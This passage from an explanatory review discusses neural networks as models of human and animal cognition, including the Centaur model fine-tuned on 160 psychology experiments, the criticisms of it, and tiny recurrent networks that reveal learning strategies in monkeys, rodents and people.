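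The comparison is rough, because the strength of a swap and a toddler's response to a sentence have no common scale, but it suggests that children learn this faster than the model. It is even weaker evidence that learners need biases specific to language. The study tested only one small transformer, and another general learner might need fewer words. Children also see what people are talking about, whereas this model had only text. If a model had learned the mechanism from 5 million words, however, that would have been strong evidence that such biases are unnecessary.

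### Which claims have met human evidence

For the main claims about people that these studies suggest, the evidence from people is uneven:

| Claim about people | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| In nested sentences, the inner verb is more prone to error than the outer one | Tested on 61 readers and supported |
| Separating the inner verb from its subject makes mismatched subjects more harmful | Tested on the same readers and not supported |
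| Filler-gap constructions share a mechanism | Earlier experiments had already found similar processing |
| The mechanism is sensitive to animacy | None from these studies |
| Rare constructions depend on the mechanisms of common ones | None from these studies |
| "Any" and "ever" have no single mechanism | None from these studies |

The claim about animacy is probably the best candidate for a new experiment. Psychologists could test it with priming, where participants read a question and then complete a sentence that could become a cleft. If the mechanism is sensitive to animacy, a question with "who" should favor clefts about a boy over clefts about a book more strongly than a question with "what" does. The question and the cleft need not share any content words, so repeated words couldn't explain the effect.

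The experiment would also need a comparison with sentences that mention people or objects but contain no gap, since reading about a person may make us more likely to mention another. If animacy mattered only when there was a gap, linguists would have a reason to reconsider how general the human mechanism is. If animacy made no difference, the effect in the models would more likely be due to how they learn or to the search that found it.

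## Networks trained to predict people's choices

The language models in the last section learned from text, and researchers used behavioral data only to test predictions. A network can also learn directly from records of what people did in experiments. It receives what a participant has seen and chosen so far, and training adjusts its weights until it predicts the next choice well, including bad choices. The trained network contains a compressed description of how those people behave. This description is tied more directly to human behavior than what the language models learned, but it teaches us little unless we can interpret it.

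Two studies that *Nature* published on the same day in July 2025 took opposite approaches. One fitted a very large network to data from 160 experiments and left the analysis of how it worked for later. The other fitted networks of a few units to data from individual animals and people, then worked out what each network had learned.

### Ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a large network, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including gambling tasks and experiments on memory and category learning. In total, 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. Each document contained one participant's whole session, with the instructions, what the participant saw on each trial, the choice and any feedback.

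They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, by training it further on new material. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. The training corrected only the model's predictions of participants' choices, not its predictions of the rest of the text.

The measure of success is a penalty for each choice:

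penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the choice the person made)

A probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22, one of 0.5 gives 0.69, and one of 0.1 gives 2.30. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on data from the rest. They compared it with Llama before fine-tuning and with cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. They also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data. The average penalties were as follows.

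| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems from a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Penalties of 0.44 and 0.56 correspond to typical probabilities of 0.64 and 0.57 for the choice the person made. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. But the comparison on new participants slightly favoured Centaur. Each specialised model used the same parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur was given the participant's earlier choices and could adjust during the session to an unusually cautious or impatient person.

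The experiments also differ in how far they depart from the training data. That data included gambling tasks with two options and with more than three, so a task with three options was only slightly new. Logical reasoning was a larger departure, but the score there is hard to interpret. Spreading the probability evenly over five answers, the usual number on that admission test, would give a penalty of 1.61. Centaur did better than Llama, but if participants were choosing only among those five answers, it did no better than an even guess.

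In all these tests, Centaur saw the person's real choices up to that point. Predicting the next choice from a real history is easier than producing a whole session. For example, a model that always copies the previous choice will predict well for someone who usually repeats themselves, but if it generates a session on its own, it will never switch. Binz and colleagues therefore also fed Centaur its own choices in three experiments, and they describe this as a much stronger test. In one gambling task, it earned an average of 54.1 points per trial, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar extent. In another experiment, its simulated participants varied in strategy much as real participants do.

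These simulations matter for one proposed use of Centaur, trying out experiments before running them on people. Musslick (2025) thinks a reliable simulator of participants would change the behavioural sciences as much as AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures, changed its field. But three experiments give little basis for trusting simulations of new ones.

### Two hundred and fifty-six digits

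Jeffrey Bowers and other psychologists made three objections in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025):

- Nobody had subjected Centaur to severe tests, so we don't know whether it shows the particular effects that matter to psychological theories.
- It has none of the basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves implausibly when an experimenter makes simple changes or gives absurd instructions.
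- Even if it behaved like a person in those cases, it is unclear what we would have learned, because predicting behaviour doesn't explain it.

The first objection is that a model can have a good average penalty and still completely miss an effect that appears in only one trial in twenty, even if the experimenters designed the study to find it.

The second objection rests on tests that Bowers and his colleagues ran. Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven, and it could be prompted to respond in one millisecond. These figures appear in a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). O'Grady (2025), reporting on the dispute for *Science*, mentions the excessive recall and superhuman reaction times.

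Digit recall is a serious problem for Centaur as a model of memory. As a transformer, Centaur has access to every digit in the prompt, so it has no built-in limit of seven. Where its recall errors resemble people's, it has presumably learned the pattern from its training data, and we can't rely on that pattern outside the range of the data. This matters less to someone who only wants to predict choices in ordinary gambling tasks.

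The evidence on reaction times is less clear, because two tests gave opposite impressions of Centaur by using different rules to turn its output into a time. Binz and colleagues assumed that people take longer when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the options. A statistical model based on this assumption accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in nearly four million human response times when the probabilities came from Centaur, and 75 per cent when they came from Llama. Bowers's test instead treated a time that Centaur produced on request as its reaction time.

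In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) call such a rule a linking hypothesis. They propose that researchers adapt the human task for the model, state the linking hypothesis, compare the model with people, and then repeat the comparison with other models or altered versions of the same one. They describe a match in a single model as "at most, proof of possibility". Only the last step can show which features of a model are necessary for the match. Binz and colleagues partly took this step by comparing Centaur with Llama, which shows that training on human choices matters but not what the training changed.

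### Behaviour without cognition

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They start from Allen Newell's complaint in the 1970s that psychology had many isolated findings and models. Newell later called for unified theories that would explain the findings with one set of mechanisms. That project produced programs known as cognitive architectures, such as Soar and ACT-R, which specify how memory works, how a person selects an action and how long each step takes. Centaur's builders proposed no mechanisms, so on this argument it has nothing to unify.

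A theory of cognition also has to rule out some patterns of behaviour. According to Orr and colleagues, no serious theory allows memories of events to become more available over time, or people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. They think Centaur could learn either pattern if the data contained it. If so, its good fit to human data doesn't favour any theory of why people forget.

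This is a strong argument against treating the fit as an explanation. There may still be something to find inside Centaur, because its weights came from training on human data, not on the imaginary data. The network must use some procedure to predict choices, and that procedure may or may not have a short description in psychological terms. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's activations predicted brain activity in scans somewhat better than Llama's did, but they left interpreting its internal representations to future work.

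Orr and colleagues also point out that the model has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because fine-tuning adjusted only about 100 million parameters, or ten per choice, and the model's developers tested it on people who were not in the training data.

Their criticism of the comparison itself is stronger. In a go/no-go task, people have to press a key quickly when they see one signal and hold back when they see another. Centaur receives a written description of the task instead. Nobody had tested people on the written version, so we don't know whether they would make the same choices as in the original. The written version also leaves out stopping a movement one has already started, which is a large part of the original task.

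### Does Centaur read the experiment?

A network could also predict choices without using what the participants saw. If people tend to repeat themselves or alternate, their past choices may be enough to predict the next one. Two studies from 2025, by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding, found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when the researchers removed the instructions or left little besides the history of choices. Each study covered only four experiments.

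Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated the test on 27 experiments. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, and ran the removal tests on eight of them. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

retention = (penalty for guessing − penalty after removal) ÷ (penalty for guessing − original penalty)

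With two options, guessing has a penalty of 0.69. If a model's penalty rises from 0.45 to 0.49 when we remove the instructions, its retention is 0.20/0.24, or about 0.83. The average results were:

| What the model receives | Retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The same layout, with placeholders for what people saw and the feedback | −0.12 |
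| Only the past choices and a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

Oh and Gobet conclude that the models rely on the content of the experiment, and that neither past choices nor the layout of the text is sufficient. The negative scores are a reason for some caution. A model that had only lost information could still guess, so a score below zero means that it made confident mistakes. Some of the drop in scores may have occurred because the models had never seen text like "a shape" in place of "a small white triangle". Models trained on the masked text would give a better measure of how much the past choices reveal.

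A second test uses no placeholders and instead shuffles the earlier trials. Shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions in an experiment with unrelated trials, where people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. It did change them in another experiment, where each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer. So the models seem to take order into account where it is relevant. However, both tests used Oh and Gobet's own small models, and Centaur itself might behave differently.

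Their work also shows that Centaur's accuracy on familiar experiments depends little on its size. On new participants in those experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur when fine-tuning could adjust enough weights. Size mattered much more on 18 new experiments, where the penalties for eight comparable models ranged from 0.79 to 1.03. On familiar experiments, the same models had all been within 0.03 of each other. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models predicted the new experiments better than the best model without fine-tuning. Training a small model on human choices therefore helps it a lot in predicting choices in the experiments it has seen, but often not much in others.

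Oh and Gobet agree with the critics that such models are not theories. They recommend using the models to estimate a noise ceiling, the best prediction possible given that people are partly unpredictable. If a good theory of some task has a penalty of 0.60 and a network reaches 0.45, people's choices contain regularities that the theory doesn't capture. The network shows only that choices are at least this predictable, since a better network might lower the penalty further. The estimate is also unreliable for experiments unlike those in the training data.

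### Finding a rule in a theory's mistakes

Researchers can use a closed network to improve a theory by looking for individual choices that the network predicts and the theory doesn't. These choices contain something the theory could have captured, whereas choices that neither can predict may be noise. Mayank Agrawal and colleagues proposed this method in 2020 under the name scientific regret minimisation.

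Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, some more accurate than others, had rated each product as good or not. The original study had considered three strategies: adding up the ratings with more weight for better experts, counting the good ratings, or following the most accurate expert who rated the two products differently. Binz and colleagues gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. One of its suggestions was that people count the good ratings and follow the best expert only to break ties. As far as Binz and colleagues know, nobody had considered this combination before.

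The researchers compared the rules using the Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit and adds a penalty for extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The new rule scored 181.7, better than the three old ones, but Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then inspected the ten choices on which Centaur and the new rule differed most. In all ten, the person had picked the product with fewer good ratings but the support of a better expert.

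Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and the two worst experts like product B. The count favours B by 2 to 1, and there is no tie to break. The researchers replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average of both strategies. In their formula, following the best expert means giving the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If a person puts 70 per cent of the emphasis on this strategy and 30 per cent on counting, the scores are:

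product A: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1

product B: 0.7 × (0.25 + 0.125) + 0.3 × 2 = 0.86

This person tends to choose A. The revised rule reached 71.7, about as good as Centaur, and anyone can understand it.

The revised rule is still a weighted sum, since averaging its two sets of weights gives 1, 0.65, 0.475 and 0.3875. It therefore doesn't support Binz and colleagues' conclusion that people combine simple strategies instead of adding up weighted ratings. The original study fixed the weights at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, whereas the revised rule lets each person's weights fall off more or less steeply. The result shows that the original weights were wrong, but it can't distinguish a person who combines two strategies from one who adds up ratings with the averaged weights, because both would make the same choices.

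The answer to the previous section's question about whether the discovery came from looking inside the network is no. The researchers used only Centaur's predictions, so any equally accurate black box would have worked. They also tested the revised rule on choices from the same experiment they had used to find it. That experiment had fewer than 100 participants, so new participants would provide a better test. Still, the method turned an accurate but opaque model into a readable claim about people, which one might think impossible given the critics' third objection.

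### A network with one unit

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses networks small enough to interpret. In its tasks, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions that have different probabilities of reward. Typically, one action is rewarded 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and after a while the probabilities switch without warning.

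Each animal had its own recurrent networks, trained to predict its choices. Their units had gates, like those in the network that tracked singular and plural subjects. After each trial, a network received the animal's last action, the result and any reward, updated its units and gave a probability for each action the animal could take next. A network with one unit has to summarise everything that has happened to the animal so far in a single number.

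The researchers compared these networks with more than 30 classical models of the same tasks, scoring all of them on trials not used for fitting. In every dataset, networks with one to four units predicted the animals' choices better than any classical model, though sometimes only modestly. A network with a given number of units also beat every classical model with the same number of changing quantities. The networks have more adjustable weights, 40 to 80 for one or two units compared with two to ten in a classical model, so they can update those quantities in more complicated ways. Adding units beyond the first few didn't help, so the animals' behaviour in these tasks seems to depend on only a few running summaries of the past.

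### Reading a strategy from a curve

The simplest classical model keeps a value for an action and updates it after each reward:

change in value = learning rate × (reward − value)

With a learning rate of 0.3 and a reward of 1, a value of 0.2 rises by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, a value of 0.5 rises by 0.15, and a value of 0.8 rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If we plot the change against the current value, the points lie on a straight line that slopes down and reaches zero at a value of 1, where the value equals the reward.

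Suppose the changes we read from a fitted network are 0.24, 0.20 and 0.06. The first and last are on the line, but the middle one is above it. Dividing 0.20 by the remaining distance of 0.5 gives a learning rate of 0.4 rather than 0.3. This animal learns faster from a reward when it values the action moderately than when it values it highly or very little. No single learning rate would reproduce all three changes, so a researcher who fitted the classical model would get a rate between 0.3 and 0.4 and miss the pattern.

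Ji-An and colleagues drew such plots for the animal's preference, which they measured by its log odds:

preference = ln(probability of the first action ÷ probability of the second)

A preference of 0 means that the animal is indifferent, and an 80 per cent chance of choosing the first action gives a preference of ln 4, or about 1.39. Each combination of action and reward has its own curve, so a task with two actions, each either rewarded or not, has four. A curve shows how far its combination moves the preference from any starting point. If the same combination kept recurring, the preference would settle where the curve crosses zero with a downward slope. For a network with one unit, the four curves describe the whole strategy.

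The plots distinguish two families of classical models. In model-free reinforcement learning, the animal adjusts the value of the action it took according to the reward it received. In Bayesian inference, it estimates the probability that each action is currently the better one.

| | Model-free learning | Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|
| An action brings no reward | Preference drifts towards indifference | Same effect as a reward for the other action |
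| A strongly disfavoured action brings a reward | Large change | Small change |
| Where preference can settle | Either action, or indifference | Either action |

The pattern in the second row could arise because an animal that is almost certain one action is better can treat a success with the other as luck. The curves for the network fitted to one monkey mostly matched the model-free column. Ordinary comparisons of the two models could have led to the same conclusion, as Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge.

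### Patterns nobody had put in a model

The monkey's curves also differed from both models. They bent, so the learning rate depended on the current preference. When the preference was strong, the two curves for unrewarded actions separated, which suggests that the animal tends to repeat its last action only when it already has a clear favourite. The two settling points were at different distances from zero, so rewards pushed the monkey further towards one action than the other. The preprint of the study, *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks*, says that no published analysis of the tasks had included these patterns. The *Nature* version says this only of most earlier analyses, and adds that the patterns reflect established principles of learning. They are probably best seen as familiar ideas that nobody had applied to these tasks.

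In classical models with forgetting, the value of an unrewarded action falls towards zero, but in a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices, it moved towards the value of the other action. Suppose the monkey chooses an action valued at 0.2, the other action is valued at 0.6, and no reward follows. With a rate of 0.3, the classical rule lowers the chosen action's value to 0.14. Moving towards the other action's value at the same rate raises it by 0.3 × 0.4 to 0.32, even though the action has just failed. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a classical model, which then predicted the monkey's choices better than a model with ordinary forgetting and nearly as well as the two-unit network.

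Rats and mice showed another pattern in a task with two stages. The first action usually led to one place and the second action to another, but one time in five the destinations swapped. Suppose the first action unexpectedly leads to the second place, and the animal finds a reward there. A model-free learner should now prefer the first action, because a reward followed it. An animal that understands the layout should prefer the second action, because it usually leads to the rewarded place. The networks fitted to several animals instead moved towards indifference between the two actions. Animals with a stronger tendency to do this also did better at the task, with a correlation of 0.62, so the tendency is unlikely to be an accident of the fitting.

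Unlike the work with Centaur, this study depended on looking at these curves to find the patterns. A better score would have shown only that the classical models had missed something. By looking at the curves, the researchers found a specific rule that they could write into a classical model and test without the network.

Ji-An and colleagues also used these plots to correct an earlier account of a network trained to earn rewards. Researchers had inferred from its behaviour in the two-stage task that it planned using a model of the task's layout. When Ji-An's team trained such a network, its curves looked much more like those of Bayesian inference, and didn't resemble those of animals doing the same task. Networks trained on the animals' choices captured the animals' behaviour, but the network trained to do the task had again learned a different solution.

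### Would the method recover a known strategy?

A flexible network can fit the same choices in several ways, as the many explanations of XOR showed, so we need to check whether the curves reflect the animal's strategy or the fitting procedure. Ji-An and colleagues simulated animals that followed known strategies, either reinforcement learning or Bayesian inference, and fitted networks to their choices. The networks predicted the choices about as well as the true strategies did, and the best network had as many units as the true strategy had changing quantities. For real animals, networks fitted to different parts of the data made consistent predictions.

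A one-unit network also leaves less room for interpretation than a circuit for XOR. The probabilities the network gives determine the preference, so two networks with different internal numbers will have the same curves if they respond in the same way to every sequence of outcomes. For the same reason, the curves describe a strategy but don't show how neurons carry it out. The simulations also covered strategies that researchers already knew, and the gated units can't produce every kind of curve, so the network might distort an unfamiliar strategy.

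The main practical drawback is the amount of data required. A network needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from one animal before it beat the classical models, and experiments on people often have only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues reduced the number of trials needed by training a large network on every individual's choices, then training a small network for each individual to match the large one's probabilities. A probability of 0.7 carries more information than a single choice, and for one mouse this method reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. However, each person's network then learns partly from other people's choices, so an apparent habit of one person may be partly a habit of the group.

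The researchers applied this method to three tasks, each with 918 to 1,961 participants. Networks with two to four units predicted choices better than classical models of the same size. The best predictions needed 5 to 20 units, which was too many to plot, so the researchers approximated the changes in preference with linear equations. In a task with four options, for example, a reward sometimes lowered the value of the options the person had not chosen. Adding such effects to classical models improved their predictions.

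In all of these tasks, people repeatedly choose among a few buttons to earn rewards. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be hard to extend to more complicated tasks. Four units are unlikely to be enough to describe how a person reads a sentence or plans a holiday.

### Keeping larger networks readable

Limiting the number of units is one way to keep a network simple. In 2023, Kevin Miller and colleagues proposed another, called disentangled recurrent networks. These can have more units, but training penalises them for carrying information from one trial to the next. A unit that doesn't improve predictions enough to offset the penalty ends up carrying almost nothing, and the remaining units tend to depend on only a few inputs each. One unit might then respond to rewards and another to past choices, so a researcher can plot each one separately. When Miller and colleagues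 fitted these networks to simulated choices from known models, they recovered the form of the models. The networks they fitted to rats' choices were also simple enough to interpret. However, the penalty favours simple networks, so if an animal really combines all this information, the network may make the animal's decision process look simpler than it is.

Maria Eckstein and colleagues (2026) kept the overall structure of a classical model but replaced its parts with networks to find out which part was inadequate. They used a large set of human choices in a reward-learning task. They questioned the classical assumption that people keep only a running value for each option. If that value starts at 0 and moves 30% of the way toward each new reward (a learning rate of 0.3), an option that pays 100 and then 30 ends up at 0.21 × 100 + 0.3 × 30 = 30, and so does an option that pays 0 and then 100.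 A learner who has kept only the value must then treat the two options alike, although one has just paid 30 and the other 100.

The models that predicted people well needed a separate memory that could hold a richer record of past events than these values do. Making the rule for updating the values more flexible was not enough. This agrees with Ji-An and colleagues' finding that networks needed more units to predict people's choices than animals', though the human tasks were also more complicated. The result is about people and based on their choices, and psychologists can use it to identify which part of the standard theory to change. The memory in the successful models is also a trained network, so researchers still have to work out what information it keeps and discards.
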